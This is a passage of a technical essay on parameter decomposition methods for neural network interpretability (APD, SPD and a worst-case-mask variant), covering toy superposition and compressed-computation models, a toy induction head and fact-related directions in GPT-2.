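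The compressed-computation model is a harder test because it seems to compute more functions than it has neurons. It takes 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero on any given input, and has to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. One MLP layer with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its output back, and the transpose of the random matrix maps the result to 100 outputs. The residual stream already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the MLP only has to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$.

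With 50 neurons, an MLP could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the others. The trained network had a lower error than this naive solution and treated all 100 inputs about equally, but it was not very accurate on any of them. When one input was 1 and the rest were 0, the matching output was about 1.6 instead of 2.

To see which neurons served which function, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly each neuron read from input $i$ by how strongly it wrote to output $i$. Each function used several neurons, and neurons contributed to several functions, so splitting the network neuron by neuron would not separate the functions.

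APD decomposed only the MLP's weights. It started with 130 components for the 100 functions because some components "die" in training, meaning that no input activates them any more. APD found a component for each function, and each component used largely the same neurons as the target model did for that function.

The two-layer version spreads the 50 neurons over two successive MLP layers, so each function can use neurons in both. Starting with 200 components, APD again found components that matched individual functions, and these components spanned both layers. The method needed no changes, but more of the components carried two functions than in the one-layer model.

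### Removing half the components

A component can match neurons and still be active when its input is off. Braun and colleagues tested for this by removing 50 components at a time, a random half of the total, in two kinds of run. In "scrubbed" runs, they spared the components for the inputs that were on. In "anti-scrubbed" runs, they removed those components along with others. If the decomposition is right, only the anti-scrubbed runs should do much damage to the model's output.

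The results were roughly as expected. When only input 42 was on, scrubbed runs barely changed the shape of the network's output over 10,000 samples. On the training data, scrubbed runs raised the error only slightly on average, while anti-scrubbed runs raised it a lot.

But the errors formed two peaks in each kind of run, where a clean decomposition would have given one. Some components partly carried a second function. If a scrubbed run removed such a component while the input for its second function was active, the error was high even though the run had kept every component assigned to the active inputs. Anti-scrubbed runs sometimes kept these components, which made the error smaller than expected.

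This supports the claim that most components specialise, but it is only a weak test of the strict ablation condition. Random halves are a small sample of the possible combinations, and the test included no partial removals.

### Why the choice of k matters

The mixed components seem to come from the limit on component activations per batch. In the compressed-computation model, each of the 100 features is active 1% of the time, so a batch of 256 inputs has 256 feature activations on average. With $k = 1$, APD allows exactly 256 component activations per batch. About half of all batches have more feature activations than this, and APD can lower its error by putting two functions into one component.

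Braun and colleagues chose $k = 1.28$, which gives 327 places, so that this almost never happens. (They give the batch size as 256 here and 2,048 in their list of settings, but the reasoning is the same for both.) An average batch has about 70 places left over, which APD still has to fill. It spread some functions over several components. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a substantial minority of features. Training with $k = 1$ reduced this problem but produced more components that each contained two complete functions.

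In the large superposition model, $k$ was only half the average number of active features. By the same reasoning, this should make APD more likely to merge columns, and the two similarity scores wouldn't detect any merging.

Sharkey told Filan that his team knew the right answer for each toy model and searched for values of $k$ that produced it. This is impossible for a language model, because nobody knows its mechanisms in advance. Filan suggested that researchers should be able to choose $k$ using the minimum description length principle, just as they can use it to choose how complicated a curve to fit to data. Sharkey replied that they would first have to fix other quantities, such as how much error to accept and how simple the components must be. He expected to find a range of reasonable trade-offs between these rather than a single best decomposition.

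The method was also sensitive to the weights on the losses, and the weight on the simplicity loss differed by a factor of almost 30 between the two superposition models. Learning rates, batch sizes and the power $p$ tended to matter much less.

Forcing every component to have rank one in each matrix helped with both problems. A rank-one component can't hold two of these functions, so in the two-layer model APD could use a smaller $k$ without merging them. With this restriction, almost no functions were spread over several components, even at $k = 1.28$. Apollo Research also mentioned in its announcement of the method that restricting the rank made training more stable. SPD later adopted rank-one pieces and dropped top-k.

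### Cost

Even with perfect settings, APD would need too much memory and computation for a language model. Each component is as large as the whole network, so splitting a model of 67 million parameters into 10,000 components would mean storing 670 billion numbers. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights $N$, which Braun and colleagues treat as the very worst case, memory grows as $N^2$. The attributions also take a lot of computation, because APD needs one backward pass for every output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary.

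Braun and colleagues gave some reasons for optimism about scaling APD. Low-rank components that occupy only a few layers would need far less memory, and theory suggests that a network with many non-interfering mechanisms must have such components. They also argued that training sparse dictionaries on every layer of a network, and then working out how they connect, might take at least as much compute. But they accepted that APD in its original form was suitable only for toy models.

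### How secure is the ground truth?

Calling the columns of $W$ the true mechanisms of the superposition models is somewhat circular. Sharkey justified the choice by saying that the columns satisfy parameter faithfulness, minimality and simplicity, which are the properties APD trains for. Recovering the columns shows that the training works, but it can't show that parts with these properties should count as mechanisms.

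Filan felt that the experiments tested whether APD can find the features a network represents rather than the steps of its algorithm, since every expected component corresponded to one input feature. Sharkey shared this worry and proposed adding a rotation in the middle of a superposition model. Every input would use the whole rotation, so APD should find one component for each feature on the way in and out, plus a single component of higher rank for the rotation.

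Braun and colleagues tested APD on one network whose mechanisms are known for certain, because they wrote its weights by hand. It computes four wavy functions of a number $x$. Each function has its own on-off input and its own set of ten neurons, mostly spread over two layers. No two functions share a neuron, which should make them easy to separate. APD found components that mostly held one function each, but it put some weights in the wrong component and added others that the network doesn't have. Small changes to the settings led to very different results, and Braun and colleagues describe the example they show as cherry-picked from many runs.

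They suggest that APD worked poorly because the network was hand-written rather than trained, or because the simplicity loss still depends on how the network is divided into layers. A component with weights in two matrices has a rank of at least one in each, so its simplicity loss is higher than that of a component that does a similar job in one matrix. APD may therefore move a mechanism's few weights in one layer into another component that already has weights in that layer.

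### Does the compressed-computation model compute in superposition?

The most serious doubts concern the compressed-computation model. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) had shown that a network can compute far more functions than it has neurons if its inputs are sparse. For example, an MLP layer with only about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, can approximately compute the logical AND of all of the roughly $m^2/2$ pairs of $m$ features. If the compressed-computation model had learned something similar, APD's success with it would suggest that the method can handle computation in superposition in trained networks.

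Braun and colleagues were careful not to claim this. They suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than it should, and coined "compressed computation" to distinguish the two ideas. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, then investigated with three other researchers. They published their conclusion in a June 2025 forum post, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, and Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence in a paper with the same title.

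The trouble comes from the random matrix that embeds the inputs. Call it $E$. If its 100 directions were exactly perpendicular, $E^\top E$ would be the identity matrix and the residual stream would deliver each input unchanged. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, with dot products of around ±0.03, so each output also receives a little of every other active input. Bhagat and colleagues write $E^\top E = I - M$, where the mixing matrix $M$ holds these small errors with their signs reversed. The residual stream delivers $x - Mx$ when it should deliver $x$, and the MLP has to make up the difference. Its real task is to compute

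$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx.$$

So the network might beat the naive solution by doing well on the second term, without computing 100 ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training the MLP directly on this target with different choices of $M$. On the pure ReLU task, ignoring a function gives an average error of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$, because its input is positive half the time and the mean square of a number between 0 and 1 is one third. The naive solution ignores half the functions, so its average error is 0.0833 per feature.

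With $M$ set to zero and sparse inputs, the trained MLP did not beat this figure. With random matrices in place of $M$, it did, and its advantage grew as the standard deviation of their entries increased up to about 0.03. To test whether the network needed $M$ only to get training started, they trained a network with $M$ and then continued training it without $M$. Its error immediately returned to the naive level.

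The weights gave further evidence of $M$'s role. The directions that the 50 neurons read from and wrote to lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where $M$ has positive eigenvalues. A plausible reason is that $M$ partly cancels the ReLU term in the remaining directions, which leaves less to compute there, so the network loses little by ignoring them.

Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the network's algorithm. Weights they derived from $M$ alone also beat 0.0833, but did not do as well as the trained network. They point out that 0.0833 is strictly the right comparison only when $M$ is zero, because a naive solution to the mixed task would need adjusting. The experiments without $M$ avoid this problem, and I expect them to convince most readers.

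This makes APD's scores less impressive, though it doesn't change them. The expected answer was 100 components that each compute one ReLU, and it is no longer clear that the network has 100 such mechanisms. Some of the ablation results would also hold for networks with quite different algorithms. For example, if only input 42 is on, the weights that read the other 99 inputs are multiplied by values close to zero, so removing them can hardly change the output. Dividing the MLP's second matrix is harder, because the functions share its neurons.

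### A replacement test

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) repaired the toy model by removing the residual connection, which eliminates $M$, and training the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose a network makes an error of size $e$ on 50 functions and none on the other 50. Spreading the errors evenly, with size $e/\sqrt2$ on all 100, gives the same total of squares, $50e^2$, but the total of fourth powers drops from $50e^4$ to $25e^4$. The new loss therefore favours networks that compute every function moderately well.

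The network trained on fourth powers of the errors computed all 100 functions about equally well, while the one trained on squared errors still computed half of them and ignored the rest. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times as high as the trained network's. Every other tested power above 2 gave the same kind of network as the fourth power.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the network's algorithm. Each input feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. The output weights then recover the feature from the set. When they copied one feature's activations onto the neurons of a second feature with a set of the same size, the strongest output was always the second feature's. Given the list of sets, a description with three adjustable numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network.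 They don't fully understand the remaining differences in the weights.

A decomposition method now has a clearer target, presumably one component per feature that contains the weights to and from that feature's set of neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on this network, but their paper doesn't report any decomposition of it.

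## How can a method learn which parts of the weights an input needs?

After training APD's components, Braun and colleagues removed random halves of them to see whether this changed the output. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) makes random removal part of training. Bushnaq and colleagues credit the idea to Stefan Heimersheim, who suggested training on an early version of a test they had used only for validation. At every step, SPD weakens many parts of the weights by random amounts, while small networks learn to predict which parts are unnecessary for each input. SPD therefore doesn't need gradient attributions or a preset number of active components.

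### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of $C$ rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top,$$

where $l$ numbers the matrices, $v_c^l$ is the direction the subcomponent reads from and $u_c^l$ is the direction it writes to. $C$ can be larger than the rank of the matrix, as superposition requires.

This form saves a lot of memory. In the 67-million-parameter language model that VPD later decomposed, an MLP matrix has 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 entries. A subcomponent of that matrix consists of one vector of length 768 and one of length 3,072, so it takes 3,840 numbers, about 614 times fewer. Ten thousand such subcomponents take 38.4 million numbers, while ten thousand APD components would take 670 billion. This comparison slightly overstates SPD's saving, because a mechanism may need several subcomponents, and SPD leaves grouping them to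 a later step. But even a component with a rank-one piece in every attention and MLP matrix of that model would take only about 55,000 numbers.

SPD also has no simplicity loss, since every subcomponent already has rank one and sits in a single matrix.

### Causal importance and random masks

For each subcomponent $c$ and input $x$, SPD predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay whole, and an importance of 0 means that it should be possible to remove any amount of it. If the importance is 0.95, up to 5% can go. SPD then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

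$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c,$$

which is equally likely to fall anywhere between $g_c(x)$ and 1. Ideally the output would stay the same for every possible choice of the random numbers. This is the strict ablation condition again, except that importance can now take any value between 0 and 1. Each training step checks one choice at random for each input.

Measuring the importances directly would take far too many runs of the target model, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict them. SPD runs the target model on the input and records the activation vector $a$ that enters the matrix. The inner product $v_c^\top a$ measures how strongly the subcomponent reads from that vector. The small network takes this number as its only input, passes it through a single hidden layer (of 16 neurons in most of the experiments) and outputs a value, which SPD clips to between 0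 and 1. With 16 neurons, each small network has 49 trainable parameters.

The masks also provide a gradient for training the small networks. A slight increase in $g_c$ raises the mask by $1 - r_c$ times as much, so if a low mask has damaged the output, gradient descent can raise the importance. Clipping would make this gradient zero for values outside the range, so SPD replaces the flat parts of the clipping function with a gentle slope where a gradient is needed.

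In a sparse autoencoder, a complicated function from activations to latents would be suspicious, because it might compute a feature that the network doesn't represent. Bushnaq and colleagues think this matters less for SPD, which should work with any way of predicting importances. The prediction only sets the range of allowed ablations, and training then checks against the target model's output whether those ablations were harmless. A prediction function that is too simple can still be inaccurate. For example, a later layer may make a subcomponent unnecessary, but a network whose only input is $v_c^\top a$ has no information about that layer, so it may mark the subcomponent as important when it isn't.

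Causal importance also differs from what philosophers and statisticians usually mean by causal dependence. Suppose two subcomponents can each do the same job, so the output changes only if both are removed. One of them must then have an importance of 1, since otherwise SPD would sometimes remove both. But the output doesn't depend on that subcomponent in the ordinary sense, because the other could do the same job. Language models seem to compensate for removed parts in this way, a behaviour known as self-repair.

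### The four losses

SPD's training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}.$$

The faithfulness loss is the same as APD's, except that SPD averages it over all the weights. Any way of writing a weight matrix as a sum minimizes this loss, including singular value decomposition and a split into one piece per neuron, because the loss doesn't depend on what the network does with an input.

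The stochastic reconstruction loss measures the distance between the target model's output and the output with random masks on every matrix:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}(x) = D\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big), \qquad W'^{\,l} = \sum_c m_c^l\, u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top.$$

One set of random masks per step is enough in practice. If this were the only loss, the small networks could give every subcomponent an importance of 1, so all the masks would be 1 and SPD would never ablate anything. The subcomponents could also sum to weights that differ from the target model's, as long as the output was right.

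The layerwise loss does the same with one matrix at a time and leaves the other matrices as they are in the target model. It is meant to give a less noisy signal than masking the whole network, which disturbs every matrix at once. If it were the only loss, it would allow the same trick with importances of 1, and it would also miss backups in different layers. If two layers can each do the same job, the network can still do it when only one of them is masked, so the loss would let subcomponents in both have an importance of 0.

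When the subcomponents add up to the original weights, the layerwise loss covers a special case of the stochastic one, in which every random number outside one matrix is 1, so adding it shouldn't change the best solution much. But Bushnaq and colleagues later reported in the VPD paper that the two losses worked better together than either did alone, because they covered a more varied set of ablations. The layerwise loss takes a lot of compute for deep networks, since it requires a separate run for each matrix.

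The last loss penalises importance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}(x) = \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p, \qquad p > 0.$$

Training with the importance penalty alone would set every importance to 0 and leave the subcomponents unconstrained. With the other losses, the penalty lowers an importance only until the random ablations start to change the network's output, and the faithfulness loss trains the subcomponents to sum to the network's actual weights.

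Random ablation can find effects that gradients miss. In the earlier example, one component adds 0.9 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1, and both have an attribution of zero. If SPD gave both an importance of 0, their masks would be random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the neuron would switch on whenever $0.9\,r_1 > r_2$. This happens in 45% of draws, so the error would soon show up in the training loss.

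### Three columns and three importances

In the six-weight network, the candidate parts are the three columns of $W$. When only the first input is on, the correct importances are $(1, 0, 0)$. Random masks on the other two columns leave the output unchanged, so the reconstruction error is zero, and the importance penalty is 1.

Importances of $(1, 1, 1)$ would also give a perfect output, but with a penalty of 3. With $(0, 0, 0)$, the penalty is 0 and the first column gets the mask $r_1$. The network applies that column twice, so the first output becomes $r_1^2$, which averages 1/3 instead of 1. The squared error averages 8/15.

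The penalty pulls the first importance slightly below 1. When $p = 1$, lowering the importance to $1 - \varepsilon$ reduces the penalty by $\beta_3\varepsilon$ and adds an average squared error of about $\tfrac43\varepsilon^2$, so the total loss is lowest when $\varepsilon = \tfrac38\beta_3$. With $\beta_3 = 0.003$, the weight that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their smallest superposition model, the importance settles at about 0.999. This affects only how far SPD may reduce the column during an ablation, not the column's length. APD's components shrank because its simplicity loss acted directly on their sizes.

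A small network whose only input is its own column's reading is enough here. The first column reads $x_1$, so its network has to return 1 when $x_1$ is clearly positive and 0 when $x_1$ is zero. When all three inputs are on, the same rule gives $(1, 1, 1)$, as the strict ablation condition requires.

### Why splitting does not pay

Sparse dictionary methods that raise each activation to a power $p$ and penalise the sum need $p$ to be at most 1. If $p$ were 2, a latent with an activation of 1 could split into two latents pointing the same way, each with an activation of ½. This would lower the penalty from 1 to ½ without changing the reconstruction.

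SPD can use $p = 2$ without this problem. Suppose a subcomponent $uv^\top$ that an input needs splits into two halves, $\tfrac12 uv^\top$ each. The network still needs both halves at full strength, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles. If each half had an importance of ½ instead, the masks would fall between ½ and 1, and on average the network would keep only three quarters of what it needs. Splitting a latent shrinks its activation, which measures the size of its contribution, but splitting a subcomponent doesn't lower its importance, which measures how much of it must stay.

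The same penalty gives SPD no reason to separate some circuits that ought to be separate. Take two circuits that read from different directions but write to the same one. Their sum is

$$u v_A^\top + u v_B^\top = u\,(v_A + v_B)^\top,$$

which still has rank one. On an input that needs only the first circuit, the merged piece costs 1, and so would a separate piece for that circuit. If an input needs both, merging is cheaper. Bushnaq and colleagues point this out in the VPD paper, which adds another penalty to deal with it.

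The importance penalty also favours mechanisms that fit into a single layer, as APD's simplicity loss did. A mechanism that uses weights in two matrices takes at least two subcomponents, so its penalty is at least twice as large as for one that does the same job in one matrix.

### Superposition, with and without a middle matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the trained toy networks from the APD experiments and on harder versions of them. For the superposition models, they used the same two scores as before, and 1 is perfect for both.

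| Superposition model | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, APD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, identity matrix added | failed | 1.000 | failed | 0.992 |
| 40 features, identity matrix added | failed | 1.000 | failed | 1.031 |

SPD almost eliminates the shrinkage. In the smallest model it started with 20 subcomponents, and training reduced the 15 it didn't need to almost nothing. The scores are also better evidence for SPD than they were for APD. Each subcomponent is rank-one, so all its columns lie along the same line, and it can't contain two complete columns of $W$ unless they do too. The columns of $W$ point from the centre of a pentagon to its corners, so no two of them lie along the same line.

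The added identity matrix sits between the two uses of $W$, so the network computes $\text{ReLU}(W^\top I\,W x + b)$. The matrix does the same thing to every feature, so it has no separate parts for different features. Like the rotation that Sharkey had proposed, it lets us test whether a method avoids splitting such a matrix by feature, which the original models couldn't show. A transcoder could keep adding narrower latents here, as with the copying layer.

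A two-dimensional identity matrix has rank two, so at least two rank-one pieces are needed to add up to it. SPD found exactly two, though it could have used 20. It also found five pieces for the columns of $W$. In the larger model it found 40 for the columns and ten for the identity matrix. These results directly support the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, though only in a simple linear case. The two pieces of the identity matrix belong together because every input needs both. They don't mean much individually, since many other pairs would add up to the same matrix.

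### A hundred functions again

In the compressed-computation model, SPD split the MLP's first matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each input. The neurons each subcomponent used closely matched the target model's. APD had found roughly the same division, but less cleanly.

APD divided the second matrix into about 100 parts that corresponded to the inputs, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which became important together even when only one input was on. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as a single rank-50 component that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream in the same way for every input. They attribute APD's result to a poor choice of $k$, and say that SPD's result fits predictions from a theory of computation in superposition that they had not yet published.

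Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure whether the second matrix held one mechanism or many, and they settled the question by running SPD. The result is plausible, but it doesn't count as recovering a known mechanism.

SPD's success with the first matrix is also less impressive than it looks. The 100 inputs enter a 1,000-dimensional stream along linearly independent directions (none is a combination of the others), so the part of the first matrix that acts on them can always be written as 100 rank-one pieces, each of which responds to exactly one input. This would be true even if the MLP had random weights. SPD still had to find those pieces, and singular value decomposition could have given at most 50, because of the matrix's rank. But SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix for this model, so it couldn't have found more. The second matrix is harder to divide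 because the functions share neurons there, and SPD leaves it whole.

None of these toy models shows what happens when a matrix contains more mechanisms than its larger dimension. SPD found 5 pieces in a 2 × 5 matrix, 40 in a 10 × 40 matrix, and 100 in a 50 × 1,000 matrix.

### More layers

In the two-layer version, with 25 neurons in each layer, the subcomponents of the two input matrices formed 100 groups, one per function. The two output matrices together formed one component of rank 50. The groups' neuron contributions were systematically a little larger than the target model's. Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't explain this, but they suspect poor settings.

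The next model had three layers of 17 neurons each and 102 functions. APD had struggled with models deeper than two layers, but SPD found 102 groups that spanned all three layers, and their neurons closely matched the target model's. The output matrices again formed a single component, of rank 51. SPD had 500 subcomponents available per matrix, so the number of groups didn't just reflect how many were available, as it might have in the one-layer model.

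The researchers did the grouping themselves, using what they knew about the toy model. They also found that the results for the two- and three-layer models depended on the random starting point, while the results from the smaller superposition experiments were consistent across starting points.

### How much tuning does SPD need?

Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD needed less tuning than APD, and some differences between the methods support this. APD's results depended heavily on $k$, which SPD doesn't have. APD's reconstruction loss also trained only the chosen components, so it couldn't correct a component that APD had wrongly left out. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 usually has a mask above 0, so it still affects the output and training can correct it. SPD also dropped the simplicity loss, which removed another setting and that loss's conflict with the faithfulness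 loss.

The strength of the importance penalty still matters. In the one-layer model, too weak a penalty left many subcomponents important for the same input, while too strong a penalty pushed the importances well below 1, which hurt the output, and split the second matrix into roughly 100 pieces instead of 50. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this extra splitting to the clipping function, whose gentle slope below zero let some masks become negative. When they kept the slope for training the small networks but stopped the masks from going below zero, the extra pieces mostly disappeared.

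The list of settings isn't good evidence of robustness by itself. The weights on the two reconstruction losses were 1 in every model, but the weight on the importance penalty ranged from 0.003 in the smallest superposition model to 0.000005 in the three-layer model. Between the two original superposition models it differed by a factor of 30, about as much as APD's weight on simplicity did, though the exponent $p$ also changed from 1 to 2, so the two weights aren't exactly comparable. SPD's success on networks where APD failed is stronger evidence, but Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to such settings.

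The right decomposition of a language model isn't known in advance, so the penalty can't be tuned to match it. In an ideal case, any positive penalty would work, however small, because the importances of unused mechanisms could fall to zero without changing the output. Real networks have interference, so the penalty has to be large enough for the method to ignore interference but small enough for it to keep the mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest estimating how much error interference could cause and allowing no more error than that. They also suggest planting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, in a language model and checking whether SPD recovers it. If hardly any importances reach 1 on a typical input, the penalty is probably too strong.

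### From single inputs to sequences

The toy networks process one vector at a time, while a transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025), Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to sequences. They worked independently of Goodfire, though they contributed to its open-source code.

A small importance network receives only the value that a subcomponent reads from one token, so it has to give two tokens the same importance if their values are the same. This may happen in the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith put a minimal, single-head attention layer in front of these networks so that each prediction could depend on other tokens and their positions. This slowed training on sequences of 1,024 tokens from nine steps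 a second to six.

They also added a reconstruction loss without randomness, in which each mask equals its importance. This loss gives a steadier signal about the lowest strength at which the parts still work. During training, they lowered the exponent $p$ from 0.9 to 0.1, which brings the penalty close to a count of the subcomponents in use.

### A toy induction head

The first target was a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. It learned a simple copying task. Each sequence has 64 tokens, and a special token appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The network has to predict the token that came right after the special token's first appearance.

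A network like this can solve the task in two steps. In the first layer, the token to be copied attends to the special token just before it, which marks it as the token that follows a special token. In the second layer, the final special token attends to the marked token and copies its identity. An induction head, a kind of attention head also found in language models, performs this second step. Each head has a query matrix and a key matrix, which determine what a token attends to, and a value matrix, which determines what information it picks up there.

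SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each of these six matrices and used 16 in total. Five of the matrices used only one each, which was important mainly at the position where the two-step account requires it. The key matrix in the first layer was a slight exception, since its subcomponent was also important at about 18% of randomly chosen other positions. The value matrix in the second layer used 11, about five of them at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because the matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, which a single direction can't do reliably.

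In the first step, the key matrix seems to line up each token with the position after it. When position information was removed from the queries as a test, the attention from the token to be copied to the special token before it fell from 1.0 to about 0.09. SPD also matched the full model's output with fewer parts than a pruning method that repeatedly removes the smallest rank-one parts given by singular value decomposition.

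The decomposed network's output matched the original's almost exactly. Its attention pattern matched closely in the second layer but not in the first. The divergence between the original and decomposed patterns, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.002 in the second layer and 0.385 in the first. Much of the first-layer mismatch may be harmless, because the task depends on only one token's attention in that layer and the loss covered only the final prediction. Even so, the decomposition describes what the network needs for this task rather than everything its first layer does.

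### Two sentences in GPT-2

The second target was GPT-2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Christensen and Smith decomposed it using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

With so little data, most of the model's weights are free for other uses. Training could put a new shortcut into them, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" straight to the output, and then mark almost everything else as unimportant. The result would be sparse but would not show how GPT-2 does the task. Christensen and Smith therefore added losses computed with only a random subset of the layers replaced by their decomposed versions. This makes a shortcut less reliable, because the layer containing it is sometimes absent, and when it is present the shortcut may interfere with the original layers that remain.

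SPD ended up with 96 active subcomponents, which Christensen and Smith describe as a 99% reduction in size compared with the whole model. Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer were important only for "obe" (the second token of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and another only for "Woods". To test what these did, the researchers went back to the original model and removed the corresponding directions from its weights:

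$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^\top W \hat{v})\,\hat{u}\hat{v}^\top,$$

where $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the subcomponent's write and read directions, scaled to length 1. This removes everything that $W$ sends from the one direction to the other, including whatever other subcomponents contribute.

The edits made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, removing the directions for both names worked best. Christensen and Smith suggest this is because "Kobe" points to basketball by itself, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name. They also tried the edits on 100 other facts written by GPT-5, to check whether the effect was specific to the two training sentences. After the golf edit, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the step from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

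Christensen and Smith take this as evidence that some facts originate in the first MLP layer. Causal tracing, an older technique that restores parts of a corrupted run to see which ones bring back the answer, had suggested that one could edit these facts anywhere from the first MLP layer to about the sixth. But an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. In the Bryant example, Christensen and Smith deleted the MLP layer where editing the fact worked best, and the model could still answer. The same test can't confirm that the first MLP layer stores the fact, because deleting that layer breaks the model altogether.

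The experiment shows that SPD can find narrow, effective edits in a real language model, but not that the directions represent golf and basketball in general. SPD only had to distinguish two sentences, so a direction that responds to one player's name and leads to the right sport would pass all of these tests. The experiment also didn't use the new attention-based importance function. Each importance network in GPT-2 received the full activation vector at its own token, but nothing from the other tokens.

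The size reduction is also hard to interpret. If no query or key subcomponents are active, the attention head still spreads its attention evenly, which may be useful. For this reason, Christensen and Smith don't compare their 96 subcomponents with the results of pruning methods. It is unclear how much of GPT-2 the work covers, because the VPD paper describes a single layer, while Christensen and Smith refer to several decomposed layers and compare the result with the whole model.

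They call their evaluation qualitative and task-specific, and say their evidence comes largely from ablations. Those ablations were random or set each mask to its predicted importance. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, no use of SPD before VPD, including this study, measured how much the output degrades when the masks are chosen to do as much damage as possible.

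## Why test a decomposition against worst-case ablations?

SPD samples masks at random, so it measures how much harm a typical ablation does. But the strict ablation condition covers every ablation of the inactive parts, and a decomposition can pass on average but fail badly for particular masks. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) therefore adds an optimiser, the adversary, that searches for the masks that change the network's output most.

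### What random masks miss

Take a network with a single weight of 1, so that its output equals its input. Write the weight as 1 plus 100 pairs of +0.1 and −0.1, and treat all 201 terms as separate parts. They add up to the right weight. Now give the first part an importance of 1 and the other 200 an importance of 0. With random masks $r_i$ and $r_i'$ on the two halves of each pair, the output on input 1 is

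$$1 + 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{100}(r_i - r_i').$$

Each mask is uniform between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the mean squared error is $200 \times 0.01/12$, or about 0.17. But if we keep every +0.1 and remove every −0.1, the output is 11 and the squared error is 100. Random masks would almost never come near this case, because by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, fewer than one draw in 30 billion changes the output by even 5.

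Smaller parts are harder to detect with random masks. With 10,000 pairs of +0.001 and −0.001, the mean squared error is below 0.002, while the worst-case squared error is still 100.

In this tiny network, training could shrink the pairs to zero. A real network may contain parts that cancel on one input but do separate jobs on others, so the decomposition has to keep them. The strict condition then requires all of them to count as important on the input where they cancel, but random masks put little pressure on training to mark them that way. In the example with random masks, giving all 200 parts an importance of 0 produces a lower loss than giving them all an importance of 1 once the weight on the importance penalty exceeds about 0.0008. With the worst masks, this threshold rises to 0.5.

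Bushnaq and colleagues write that they had under-appreciated this problem until they tried SPD on language models. Training with random masks alone had been enough for many toy models, but on language models it produced decompositions for which an adversary could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. When they repeated their main training run without the adversarial loss, the resulting decomposition predicted text less well, especially when the masks on unimportant subcomponents were close to zero.

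### One component per input

An extreme example shows why the condition has to cover every combination. For each input $x$ in the training data, Bushnaq and colleagues invent a component $\theta_x$ that gives the target model's output on that input, and they assign it an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. A last component, whose importance is always 0, is the difference between the target model's weights and the sum of the other components. If we remove all the unimportant components together, the output is right on every training input, and each input needs only one component. But this decomposition was built without looking inside the target model. It is a lookup table, and it can't predict what the model does on new inputs.

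The strict condition excludes this lookup table because nothing makes the invented components harmless on one another's inputs. It excluded the earlier collection of expert networks for the same reason.

Feature splitting is a milder version of the same trick. The two-dimensional copying layer can be split into eight rank-one pieces of full strength, with directions 22.5° apart, plus a ninth part. The eight pieces add up to four times the copying map, so the ninth part is minus three times the map, which makes the total correct. If an input of length 1 lies along one of the eight directions and only the matching piece is marked as important, masks equal to the importances give exactly the right output, and the importance penalty is 1. An ordinary split into two perpendicular pieces would have a penalty of 2 on most of these inputs, so feature splitting appears to be better.

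This kind of splitting stops helping once the other parts have to be harmless to remove. If we keep all eight pieces and remove the ninth part, the output is four times its correct length, a squared error of 9. Random masks give a mean squared error of 1, the same as if the layer had no output, so detecting this kind of splitting doesn't require an adversary.

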